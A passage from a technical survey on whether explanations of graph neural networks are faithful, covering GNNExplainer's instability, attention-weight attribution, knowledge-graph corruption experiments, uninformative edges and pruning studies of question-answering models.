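| Random nuclei | 3.39 | 3.00 | −0.86 |

GNNExplainer separated the classes best, but the two gradient methods agreed more closely with the pathologists. GraphLRP agreed with them no better than a random choice of nuclei. For benign and atypical tissue, the hardest pair for the GNN to distinguish, no explainer showed positive agreement with the pathologists. Each comparison used only five properties.

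The study is far more informative than a few pictures because it covers a large dataset and includes a random baseline. By contrast, *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports concepts that were extracted from a tissue GNN and interpreted by eye. One of the two concepts behind a diagnosis of invasive cancer seemed to correspond to dividing cells, but the paper gives no comparable score to test that interpretation.

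However, Jaume and colleagues' scores measure plausibility. An explainer could highlight the largest nuclei whenever the GNN predicted "malignant" and the smallest whenever it predicted "benign". It would separate the classes very well and agree with pathologists who consider size important, even if the GNN had relied on something else. Jaume and colleagues chose these scores partly because they found the usual fidelity measures unsatisfactory. They note that GNNExplainer optimises its explanation to reproduce the model's prediction, so a test of whether the explanation preserves that prediction is biased in its favour.

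### Equally accurate models with different explanations

An explanation that is supposed to show which features matter for a task should not change much when someone retrains the same model. *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026, *Journal of Complex Networks*) found that GNNExplainer's output changes a great deal.

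They trained GNNs to distinguish two kinds of artificial graph with 300 nodes. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges join nodes at random. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many neighbours, which produces a few well-connected hubs. Each node had four features: its number of neighbours, its neighbours' average number of neighbours, how often its neighbours are connected to each other, and its core number, which measures how deep it lies in a densely connected part of the graph. They used three types of GNN with one to four layers, and every model classified the graphs with 100% accuracy.

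Because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how many neighbours their nodes have, the researchers expected that feature to matter most. But GNNExplainer often rated the core number or the neighbours' average number of neighbours as at least as important. The ratings also changed with the type of GNN, the number of layers, the length of the node vectors and the random seed. Only the low rating for connections among neighbours stayed fairly constant. The results were similar for randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and a network of US airports, and accuracy was again perfect.

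The disagreement with theory is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than the instability is. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph adds three edges, as the settings suggest, nearly every node has a core number of three, whereas core numbers vary in a random graph. A model could therefore solve the task from core numbers, and if it did, an explanation that highlights them would be correct.

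The effect of the random seed is harder to dismiss, but it has two possible causes. Retraining may produce a model that uses different features, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. GNNExplainer's optimisation may also arrive at a different mask. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov say that either or both could be responsible. Running GNNExplainer many times on one trained model would help separate the two causes, because any variation would then come from the explainer.

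In either case, an explanation of one trained model doesn't support a general conclusion about the task. A doctor using the readmission model can't infer from one run that a highlighted laboratory result matters for readmission in general. The risk of a wrong inference may be larger with health records than with artificial graphs, since health records contain many overlapping measurements that could substitute for each other.

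### Graphs unlike anything in the training data

GNNExplainer and similar methods rely on the assumption that if masking an edge changes the prediction, the edge carried information the model needed. But the prediction may change only because the masked graph is unlike the training data, which is also a problem with the Extension Sufficiency Test.

Luo and colleagues identified one cause. Multiplying a message by a number below 1 weakens the information in it, but it also makes the message smaller, so the later layers receive unusually small inputs. Let $S$ be the average squared length of the messages in a layer, $\rho_e$ the mask value of edge $e$, and $\eta_e$ that edge's share of the total squared length. They proved that

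$$\frac{S_{\text{masked}}}{S}\le 1-\sum_e(1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

If the edges outside an explanation account for 60% of the total and each has a mask value of 0.5, then $S$ falls to at most $1-0.75\times0.6=0.55$ of its original value. The effect accumulates over the layers and occurs even when the explanation is correct. When Luo and colleagues masked everything except the edges known to determine the label, the model's internal vectors still moved away from those of the original graph.

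Shrinkage could be especially misleading in a multimodal model that combines the outputs of a graph network and a text network. Masking edges may shrink the graph network's output, giving the text more influence on the answer. An edge could then look important because it helped keep that output at its usual size, even if the information it carried was irrelevant.

Earlier remedies mostly tried to choose better subgraphs or to correct the model's response to them. Luo and colleagues describe methods from 2023 and 2024, D4Explainer and ProxyExplainer, that aim for explanations resembling real graphs, and work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that adds a correction based on confidence. Their own method, NICE, instead changes what happens to a masked message. It replaces part of the message $m$ with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

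$$\tilde m=\sqrt{\rho}\,m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

The message is intact when $\rho=1$ and pure noise when $\rho=0$, but its average squared length is the same for every $\rho$. NICE starts with noise on every edge, learns which messages it must restore to recover the prediction, and scores each edge by how much restoring its message helps. Across the eight datasets, it ranked the correct edges 7.6% better on average than the best competing method.

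Noise of the right length still isn't a natural input. A message in a random direction may mean nothing to the model or may resemble evidence for a different answer. NICE averages over many random draws to reduce this risk, and penalises explanations whose effect varies a lot between them. NICE removes the known problem of shrinking messages, but researchers would need further tests to show that the model responds normally to the noise.

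Explainers that remove edges one at a time can also miss effects that edges have only in combination. In a molecule, for example, a nitro group has chemical effects that its separate bonds don't have. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding up the scores of the individual bonds therefore underestimates the group's effect. Its method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into clusters and measures how the prediction changes when a whole cluster is removed. Removing clusters could also help with a photograph of three dogs, where removing any single dog leaves the answer unchanged but removing all three reverses it. However, SeeExplainer forms clusters around the nodes with the most neighbours, without using the trained model, so it would group the three dogs together only if the graph happened to connect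 them closely. Removing a larger piece also leaves a graph that is less like those the model was trained on.

### What an attention weight leaves out

Attention weights avoid these problems because reading them requires no change to the graph. They also require no extra computation, which is one reason papers on multimodal models often display them. But a weight describes only one step of the calculation, and later steps can also affect the prediction.

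The effect of an attention weight, like that of an efficacy in the Dynamic Fusion Graph, depends on the vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes ten times as much as a weight of 0.5 on one of length 0.1. In a multimodal graph, text and image vectors may well differ in length, so the same weight on each may not mean the same influence.

Models with several attention heads give each edge one weight per head. If one head gives an edge 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5. That average would greatly understate the edge's influence if the rest of the network depended almost entirely on the first head.

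With several layers, the same edge can also act more than once, and its effect depends on where it lies. In the earlier example with the dog, the person and the frisbee, the edges from the person to the dog and from the frisbee to the person both have a weight of 0.3 in each of two layers, so averaging over the layers gives them equal scores. But the edge from the person to the dog affects the dog's final vector much more. In the second layer, it passes information directly to the dog with a weight of 0.3. It also passes information in the first layer, and the dog node keeps half of that in the second through its connection to itself, called a self-loop. This adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, for a total of 0.45. The frisbee's information reaches the dog only through the person, which gives the share of 0.09 calculated earlier. What the frisbee sends to the person in the second layer arrives too late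 to affect the dog.

In a related criticism, Ying and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an edge can be essential to the prediction for one node and irrelevant to the prediction for another, but its attention weight is the same for both.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention weights concerns models that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on sentiment, news topics, medical notes and question answering.

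The attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. For recurrent networks, the average rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on messages about hockey and baseball. Comparing attention with the effect of deleting each word gave similar results. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other more than either did with attention, so the mismatch wasn't just a sign that all such measures are unreliable.

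Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction, and often found them. In one negative film review, the model's highest weight was on "waste". The alternative weights emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 in both cases.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They argued that a fair test has to consider the whole model, since attention weights are only one part of it, and training might not produce the weights that someone substitutes by hand. They proposed four tests. The first replaces the attention weights with equal ones to find out whether the model needs attention at all. The second measures how much the weights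 normally vary between random seeds. The third freezes a trained model's attention weights and reuses them to guide a simpler model. The fourth trains a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention. Misleading weights did exist, but the simpler model performed poorly with them, which suggests that the original weights contained information about the task that the substitutes lacked.

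The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a high weight on a word doesn't establish that the word was responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights may still be meaningful. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that researchers who want to find the inputs that mattered most should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradient-based ones. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

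When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the sports messages. In a recurrent network, each word's vector contains information about the surrounding words, so attention to "was" can bring in information about "waste". Message passing similarly adds information about neighbouring nodes to each node's vector. This suggests that attention weights should be easier to interpret in the first layer of a GNN than in later ones, provided the initial vectors don't contain information from elsewhere.

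The equal-weights test would also be easy to run on a multimodal graph. If a model is just as accurate when every neighbour counts equally, we can learn little about how it solves the task from the thickness of the lines in a drawing of its attention weights.

### Combining attention across layers

Graph attention networks may be more interpretable than averaged weights make them look. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, proposed a method called GATT, which adds up an edge's contributions along every route to the node of interest, as in the calculation for the dog. For a network with two layers, the score of the edge from $i$ to $j$ in the prediction for node $v$ is

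$$\phi^{v}_{i\to j}=\mathbf 1[j=v]\,\alpha^{(2)}_{vi}+\alpha^{(2)}_{vj}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{ji}$$

where $\alpha^{(1)}$ and $\alpha^{(2)}$ are the attention weights in the two layers. The first term counts only if the edge leads directly to $v$. GATT requires no training and always gives the same answer for the same model, so it avoids one possible source of GNNExplainer's instability.

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues weakened one edge at a time and compared the drop in the model's confidence with the edge's score. They did this for 100 nodes in each of seven datasets, such as papers linked by citations. For the standard graph attention network with two layers, the correlation was 0.69 to 0.88 with GATT but only 0.08 to 0.37 with averaged weights. Averaging may therefore explain much of attention's poor reputation in GNNs.

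For GATv2, a later version with a more flexible attention formula, the correlation was much weaker, between 0.05 and 0.27 with GATT and close to zero with averaged weights. GATT was better at predicting which edges would change GATv2's predicted label, scoring between 0.73 and 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based GNNs are "highly explainable", but the GATv2 results support that only for changes in label, not in confidence.

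The test may be partly responsible. It was meant to weaken an edge without deleting it, by setting the edge's score to zero before the softmax. An edge with a score of zero still receives attention, and the change would strengthen edges whose scores were negative. For example, if two neighbours both have a score of −1, each gets a weight of 0.5, and changing one score to 0 raises that neighbour's weight to 0.73.

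Shin and colleagues also compared GATT with GNNExplainer on two artificial tasks with known answers. In one, the label depends on a house-shaped pattern, and in the other on the path from an infected node. These are the scores for networks with three layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Network | Task | GATT | Averaged attention | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | House pattern | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
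| Standard | Infection path | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| GATv2 | House pattern | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| GATv2 | Infection path | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

GATT did best in all four rows. For GATv2 on the infection task, averaged attention was slightly worse than chance. GATT uses only the attention weights, so it does not capture differences between the value vectors. The main experiments used a single head, although Shin and colleagues report the same pattern with several heads.

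GATT is better suited to models that make a prediction for one node, such as a patient, than to models that use the graph as one step among several. In Norcliffe-Brown and colleagues' question-answering model, it could estimate how much each region contributes to another region's final vector. But the attention weights don't show how the model then combines the regions and the question into an answer. A gradient or a masking test can cover the whole calculation up to the answer, but masking reintroduces the problem of unnatural inputs.

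## Experiments that change or remove the graph

Researchers can corrupt or remove the graph and measure the effect on accuracy. This tests the graph as a whole, rather than which edges mattered for one prediction. If a model answers "the frisbee" because the person is holding it, changing "holding" to "behind" throughout the dataset should cause more wrong answers.

If accuracy doesn't fall when the edges are wrong, that undermines the claim that the model reasons over the relations the edges represent, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the graph. The model may still use the list of objects or the number of connections each one has. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 right answers could become wrong and 100 wrong answers could become right.

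The meaning of the result also depends on whether the researchers retrain the model. Testing a trained model on a corrupted graph shows how much that model relies on the graph, but accuracy may fall only because the corrupted graph is unlike the training data. Retraining on the corrupted graph avoids this problem, although the retrained model can learn to get the same information from somewhere else. Retraining therefore shows whether the task requires the graph, but not whether the original model used it.

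### Corrupting a knowledge graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested models that combine text with a knowledge graph. Two of them, RN and MHGRN, answer multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts such as (child, at location, classroom). For each possible answer, a language model called BERT converts the question and answer into a vector $h_{\text{text}}$. A graph encoder converts the part of ConceptNet that contains the entities they mention into a vector $h_{\text{graph}}$. A small network $F$ then scores the answer from both:

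$$S=F\big([h_{\text{text}}\,\|\,h_{\text{graph}}]\big)$$

The researchers trained each model on the original graph, froze it, and then corrupted every edge. They used four simple methods:

- Relation swapping exchanges the relations of two randomly chosen edges.
- Relation replacement gives an edge the least plausible relation available.
- Edge rewiring connects an entity to one that was not previously its neighbour.
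- Edge deletion removes all but ten edges from the entire graph.

The fifth method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. The program picks an entity at random, selects one of its edges, and chooses a new relation for it from the least plausible ones. The reward is higher when the frozen model's answers are closer to the correct ones. The program therefore searches for a graph that makes little sense to people but still works for the model.

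To check how badly each method damaged the graph, Raman and colleagues trained a separate model $s$ to judge whether a fact is likely to belong to the original graph. They averaged its scores over all the edges $T'$ of the corrupted one:

$$\mathrm{ATS}=\frac{1}{|T'|}\sum_{(a,r,b)\in T'}s(a,r,b)$$

The original ConceptNet scored 0.940 and the learned method's graph for MHGRN scored 0.314. The measure doesn't detect missing facts, so the graph with only ten edges scored 0.933. Two further measures compare the changed graph with the original, the first by how tightly each entity's neighbours are connected and the second by how many neighbours it has. Both give 1 for identical graphs. Relation swapping scored only 0.144 and 0.006, although it leaves the same pairs of entities connected, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the connections changed.

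These are the accuracies on two sets of questions, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, in percent:

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| None (text-only model) | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
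| Edges rewired | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Relations replaced by the learned method | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |

On CommonsenseQA, swapping the relations lowers MHGRN's score by 3.8 points, which is everything it gained from the graph. Yet when the learned method replaced the relations with implausible ones, the model kept more than half of that gain. MHGRN is therefore sensitive to relation labels, but it can benefit from wrong ones. Because the learned method was rewarded for correct answers, it could search for false labels that happened to push the model towards those answers. The experiment proves that such graphs exist, but not that the model uses the true labels in an equally arbitrary way.

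On OpenBookQA, the labels and connections hardly matter. MHGRN is 6 points more accurate than the text-only model, but deleting almost the whole graph reduces its accuracy by only 0.4 points. Raman and colleagues ran three controls that help explain this:

| Control | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|
| Graph vector replaced with zeros | 53.99 | 66.40 |
| Graph vector replaced with random numbers | 52.48 | 65.90 |
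| Entity and relation vectors replaced with random numbers | 54.03 | 64.85 |

When the graph vector is set to zero, MHGRN receives nothing from ConceptNet but keeps 4.4 points of its 6-point improvement on OpenBookQA. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from using the graph when it answers. Training with a graph may have changed how the model processes text. The other 1.6 points require a graph vector, but the model keeps most of them with only ten edges left. They may come from the entities themselves, since replacing the entity and relation vectors with random ones hurts performance more than deleting the edges.

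The controls give a different result on CommonsenseQA. Random vectors lower accuracy to roughly that of the text-only model, while the graph from the learned method keeps it above that level. That graph therefore gives the model some useful signal, even though most of the statements in it are false. A later model, Graph Soft Counter, uses the graph for little more than counting, which also suggests that these question-answering models need less from the graph than their designers assumed.

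### Recommendations from false facts

Raman and colleagues also tested KGCN and RippleNet, which recommend films or music using a knowledge graph about the items. These are the results for films, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Graph | KGCN | RippleNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Relations swapped | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Edges rewired | 96.24 | 93.42 |
| Random neighbours | 96.21 | 92.11 |
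| Almost all edges deleted | 90.36 | 90.22 |
| None (model without a graph) | 91.30 | 91.30 |

Swapping the relations makes no difference to either model. Random neighbours remove most of RippleNet's advantage over the model without a graph, so RippleNet does need the right connections. KGCN needs neighbours, but it hardly matters which ones, so it depends mainly on receiving messages. This may be because a node that receives none has a vector unlike those in training. If the researchers had only deleted edges, KGCN would have seemed to depend on the facts in its graph.

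In a larger test, *KG4RecEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained ten recommenders on four datasets of films, books and music, and scored each one by how high the first item a user liked appeared in its ranking. When they replaced facts with random ones and retrained the models, only KGIN became steadily worse as the share of false facts increased. The others stayed between 87% and 102% of their original scores. With every fact false, KTUP lost only 0.3% on average.

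Removing the facts, so that each item was connected only to itself, barely changed KGCN's score on a film dataset (from 0.705 to 0.706) but reduced that of a newer model, KGRec, from 0.672 to 0.363. The KGCN result differs from that of Raman and colleagues, who found that deleting edges did a lot of damage. The two experiments used different datasets and measures, but retraining could also plausibly explain the difference, because a model trained without neighbours doesn't learn to depend on them.

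Recommenders like these can offer reasons such as "you bought cola, and Sprite is also a soda". If a model is just as accurate when the graph it is trained on misclassifies products such as Sprite, its accuracy is no evidence that such reasons explain its recommendations. The model trained on correct facts may still use them, but showing this requires testing that model.

Neither study used images or sound. Their results are most relevant to multimodal models that add a knowledge graph to a strong encoder, because the encoder may already provide most of what the task needs.

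### Edges that influence predictions but carry no information

An edge may carry no information about the correct label even when changing it affects the model's output. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a task in which each graph's label depended only on the sum of its nodes' features, and every possible edge was included at random with a probability of one half.

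The network had an easy way to ignore the edges. Leaving out some details, each layer computes

$$h_i'=W_1h_i+W_2\sum_{j\in N(i)}h_j$$

where $W_1$ applies to the node's own vector and $W_2$ to its neighbours' vectors. Setting $W_2$ to zero removes the graph from the calculation. But training didn't lead to this solution. The network reached 94.5% accuracy with the random edges, compared with 97.5% when the researchers trained the same network without edges. In a related experiment with several kinds of graph, the weights in $W_2$ were larger overall than those in $W_1$ whenever the graphs had edges.

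The researchers explain this mathematically for a network with one layer that adds up its node vectors. If node $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, its features $x_i$ reach each of them once, so the total is

$$f=w_1\cdot\sum_i x_i+w_2\cdot\sum_i d_i\,x_i$$

Many values of $w_1$ and $w_2$ can fit the training labels. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards the pair that minimises $\|w_1\|^2+\|w_2\|^2$. If every node has $r$ neighbours, a change in $w_2$ has $r$ times the effect of the same change in $w_1$, so using the edges keeps the weights smaller. The researchers proved that the result is $w_2=r\,w_1$.

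A node with $d$ neighbours then counts in proportion to $1+rd$. After a network is trained on graphs where every node has five neighbours, it weights each node in those graphs by $26w_1$. This does no harm, because all nodes count equally. But in a star-shaped graph of 20 nodes, the central node has 19 neighbours and a weight of $96w_1$, while each outer node has one neighbour and a weight of $6w_1$. The centre has 16 times the influence of any other node, although the correct label depends equally on all nodes. In the researchers' experiment, a network trained on graphs with five neighbours per node was 100% accurate on random graphs but only 75.9% accurate on stars.

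Suppose someone deletes one edge from a graph in which every node has five neighbours. Over two layers, each of the two nodes it joined now receives information from 21 nodes, including itself, instead of 26, and the prediction may change. If it does, an explainer that highlights this edge is faithful. But the edge was placed without regard to the label, so a user who looks for meaning in it would be misled. Faithfulness tests can't detect this error because they compare the explanation with the model, not with the world.

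This network had no competing source of information. A multimodal model with a strong text or image encoder might put less weight on uninformative edges, but the result gives no reason to think it would ignore them.

### Replacing a real graph with a meaningless one

Uninformative edges can even improve accuracy. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added edges between nodes with few neighbours and marked them so that the network could tell them from the original edges. This improved average results for four types of GNN on all eleven datasets. On NCI1, a dataset of molecules, one type's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80.1%, although the new edges didn't represent chemical bonds.

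Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate graph learning, went further and discarded the real edges. They replaced the bonds in molecules with a Cayley graph, a fixed pattern in which every node has the same number of neighbours and information spreads quickly. The pattern has no connection to the molecule's chemistry. These are the average scores over three training runs, where 50 is chance:

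| Dataset | No edges | GraphConv: real / Cayley | GIN: real / Cayley | GAT: real / Cayley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolHIV | 63.78 | 68.24 / 67.91 | 69.65 / 68.61 | 67.21 / 67.80 |
| MolBBBP | 64.90 | 64.11 / 61.60 | 66.73 / 58.35 | 66.62 / 60.31 |
| MolBACE | 51.76 | 63.18 / 56.94 | 53.44 / 56.94 | 53.21 / 62.75 |

The paper reports that the Cayley graph matched or beat the real one in five of nine comparisons. Its average was higher in only three, and the other two count as matches because the difference was within the variation between runs, which was sometimes large. For GIN on MolBACE, the Cayley graph led by 3.5 points, but its standard deviation was 12.4 points, so the lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

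On MolHIV, all three networks scored about 4 to 5 points higher with the Cayley graph than the model without edges did. Some of the benefit of a graph can therefore come from letting nodes exchange information, regardless of which nodes are connected. If researchers compare a multimodal model only with a version that has no graph, they could wrongly attribute this general benefit to relations such as "holding".

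*No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) compared real graphs with empty, complete and random ones on 13 datasets, and also replaced the node features. The researchers tuned three types of GNN for each version and ran the best one 100 times, which makes the results more reliable. On three datasets, MolHIV, NCI1 and the collaboration network COLLAB, the original data beat every altered version. On five others, they found no sign that the original edges or features helped. On DD, a protein dataset, GNNs did better with random edges than with the real ones.

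On MolHIV, random and complete graphs worked better than no edges, and the real bonds worked better still. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having connections at all, and part from having the right ones. To separate the two, an experiment needs both a control with no edges and a control with random or complete graphs.

### Tests on multimodal graphs

Researchers have rarely tested multimodal graphs this thoroughly. They usually run an ablation, in which they remove one component, retrain the model and report the change in accuracy.

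In visual question answering, removing relations tends to have a small effect, like the 1.2-point loss in Zhang and Chao's model. *Joint learning of object graph and relation graph for visual question answering* (2022) reports a loss of 0.7% from removing relations, compared with 3.6% from removing objects' attributes, such as their colour. This model, too, seems to rely more on the objects themselves than on the relations between them.

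The loss may still be concentrated in questions about relations. *Scene Graph Reasoning with Prior Visual Relationship for Visual Question Answering* (2018) allows a rough check. Adding a network that passes messages over the scene graph raised overall accuracy by 1.41 points and the score for relations by 1.33. If the network helped mainly by using the relations, we would expect the relation score to rise more than overall accuracy. A better test would swap relation labels, such as "holding" and "behind", but keep the connections, to separate the effect of a relation's meaning from the general benefit of passing messages.

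Models that recognise emotions in conversation present a different problem, because their graphs often contain no specific information that could be false. *MMGCN* (2021) gives every utterance three nodes, for text, sound and vision. It joins each node to all others of the same modality in the conversation and to the other two nodes of the same utterance. Ten utterances produce 30 nodes and 165 edges, of which 135 join nodes of the same modality. Shuffling the utterances within a modality would not change those 135 edges. Only the weights, which the model calculates from the nodes' vectors, distinguish one connection from another.

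Such a graph may contain more connections than the task needs. *LineConGraphs* (2023) compared graphs that connect every pair of utterances in a conversation with graphs that join the utterances in a line. With one common type of GNN, the line graphs did better on two standard datasets, IEMOCAP and MELD. The comparison concerns connections between utterances, so it doesn't show whether connections between modalities are necessary.

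*Masked Graph Learning with Recurrent Alignment for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2024) also criticises fully connected graphs for adding redundant or noisy information. Its model randomly masks entries of the adjacency matrix. A model that has learned to work with missing edges may stay accurate when researchers delete some of them, even if it normally uses those edges, so a deletion test could understate how much the graph matters.

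The clearest negative result for a learned multimodal graph comes from product recommendation. *Mining Latent Structures for Multimedia Recommendation* (2021) introduced LATTICE, which builds a graph of items from their multimodal features and adjusts it during training. The paper describes this as discovering "latent item relationships". *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2022) tested the graph learning and found that it "plays a trivial role" in LATTICE's performance. The performance depended instead on the initial graph, which connects items with similar features. Its new model therefore keeps that graph fixed.

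The graph can still be useful despite this result, but an edge drawn between two products is weak evidence that the model discovered a relationship between them. The edge mostly means that their features were already similar before training began.

In medical graphs, the effect of the connections varies by dataset. *Graph-in-Graph (GiG)* (2022) compares learned graphs with random ones and with ones that join the most similar cases. When predicting people's sex from the Human Connectome Project, a brain dataset, a suitable graph improved results by at least 4.78% over a model that didn't connect people, while an unsuitable graph could make results worse than that model's. On Tox21, a dataset about toxic chemicals, random and similarity-based connections gave similar results.

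### Removing parts of a retrieved path

Some newer systems give a knowledge graph to a large language model as text instead of processing it with a GNN. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) describes one that answers medical questions. It finds the entities in a question, looks up the shortest path between them in a knowledge graph, and turns the path into sentences for the language model. To explain an answer, it removes one piece of the path at a time and checks whether the answer changes.

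The researchers removed single nodes, single edges and "sub-paths" consisting of two nodes and the edge between them. They report how these compared on two sets of questions:

| Questions | Examples | Node | Edge | Sub-path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 128 | 41 | 30 | 57 |
| MMLU | 37 | 6 | 8 | 23 |

The table appears to count the examples in which each kind of removal had the greatest influence, since each row adds up to the number of examples and the researchers describe finding the most influential kind in each one. On this reading, removing a sub-path had the most influence in 57 of 128 examples, but the table doesn't show how often it changed the answer. Removing a sub-path would also be expected to have more influence, since it takes away more of the text.

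A changed answer isn't necessarily a worse one, as the paper's example shows. The question asks whether a baby's condition is an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The baby's missing kidneys led to too little amniotic fluid, which led to underdeveloped lungs. The system answered "an association", but the correct term is "a sequence" because each problem caused the next.

The path connected the lung condition to the lack of fluid through a third condition, persistent pulmonary hypertension. When the researchers removed that condition, the answer changed to "a sequence", which was correct. The system then presented persistent pulmonary hypertension to the user as the most important condition for answering the question. A user would probably take this explanation as support for the original answer, although the condition had caused the error.

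The example also raises doubts about the removals. Removing only the middle node leaves the statement about what the lung condition "is risk factor for" incomplete. Removing the second half of the path, which includes the same node and the lack of fluid, left the answer unchanged. The incomplete statement may have affected the model more than the missing fact did. Replacing the node with an unrelated condition would test this, because the statement would stay complete.

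### Cases where the right edges matter

Other models do depend on having the right connections. *SceneProp* (2025) combines a neural network with a Markov random field, a statistical model in which connected variables constrain each other. It isn't a typical GNN, but it takes both an image and a small scene graph as input. The graph might describe a person holding a frisbee, and the model has to find the region of the image that matches each node.

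The researchers deleted edges at random from the same scene graphs while keeping all the nodes. Performance fell consistently as they deleted more edges, whether the original graph had few relations or many. They used the same graphs throughout, which matters because graphs with more relations may also come with easier or harder images. The result makes sense for this task, because if a photograph contains three people, "person" alone can't identify the right one, but "holding a frisbee" can. When the task is to answer questions about a photograph, there are often other ways to guess the answer.

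Deleting an edge removes both the connection and its name, so this test doesn't show that the model distinguishes "holding" from "behind". The model might benefit just from the person and the frisbee being connected.

*Discourse-Aware Graph Networks for Textual Logical Reasoning* (2022) tests its model with wrong connections. The model answers questions about written arguments, using a graph that links passages by their logical role, such as a reason and its conclusion. Connecting every pair of passages lowered accuracy on the test questions to 56.10%, and connecting them at random also lowered it. Unlike KGCN's, this model's accuracy depends on which neighbours each passage has. The model processes only text, but the same test could be run on a scene graph.

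Experiments can also test the labels on edges separately from the connections. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a GNN to graphs of a language model's written reasoning, in which edges have types such as "inference" and "background". The researchers hid one type at a time by giving its edges a neutral label, so the GNN still passed messages along them. Accuracy was 63.0% without the "inference" label and 67.6% without "meta-reflection". Since the connections were the same, the difference must come from the labels, although a label that appears on more edges would probably also matter more.

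## Pruning and probing the inside of the network

Researchers study what the network computes from the graph mainly by pruning and probing, because changing the graph and measuring accuracy doesn't show this. Pruning removes parts of the network, such as weights or whole layers, to find out how much can be removed before accuracy falls. Probing trains a small model, called a probe, to predict a chosen property from the network's internal vectors.

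### Pruning question-answering models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, pruned KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN, three models that answer multiple-choice questions using a language model and ConceptNet. As *QA-GNN* (2021) describes, QA-GNN builds a graph for each possible answer, with a context node that represents the question and answer together and is connected to the entities they mention. Each entity starts with a vector from a language model and a score for its relevance to the question. Each edge's vector encodes its relation, such as "at location", and the types of the two nodes it joins, such as "question entity" and "answer entity".

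The pruning method, sparse variational dropout, adds random noise to each weight during training, giving it mean $\theta$ and variance $\alpha\theta^2$. Training adjusts both $\theta$ and $\alpha$ to optimize an objective that rewards both correct answers and noise. If the answers depend on the exact value of a weight, noise makes them worse, so $\alpha$ stays low. Otherwise $\alpha$ grows, $\theta$ shrinks towards zero, and the method deletes the weight.

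Pruning didn't reduce accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, KagNet's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.5%, MHGRN's from 71.1% to 72.7% and QA-GNN's from 73.4% to 73.6%. In all three models, pruning removed almost all the weights that process the entities' initial vectors. In QA-GNN, the layer for relevance scores was also dispensable, but the edge encoder, which processes the relation and the two node types, kept a large share of its weights. A separate layer for node types lost most of its weights, perhaps because the edge encoder already receives the same information.

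Pruning also removed most of the weights in the layers that compute queries and keys for attention. If all the weights in the query layer were zero, every neighbour would get equal attention, so a plot of the attention weights would be uninformative.

But the pruning involved retraining, so these results don't show that the original models ignored the entities' vectors. When Raman and colleagues replaced MHGRN's entity and relation vectors with random numbers, its accuracy fell by about 3 points, so an unpruned model may well depend on these vectors.

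### The Graph Soft Counter

Wang and colleagues then built a much simpler model, the Graph Soft Counter, which keeps little more than the edge encoder. It represents each node and edge by a single number instead of a long vector. The edge encoder, a small two-layer network, converts the relation and node types of each edge into a "soft count" between 0 and 1. Everything after that is addition:

1. Every node starts at 0.
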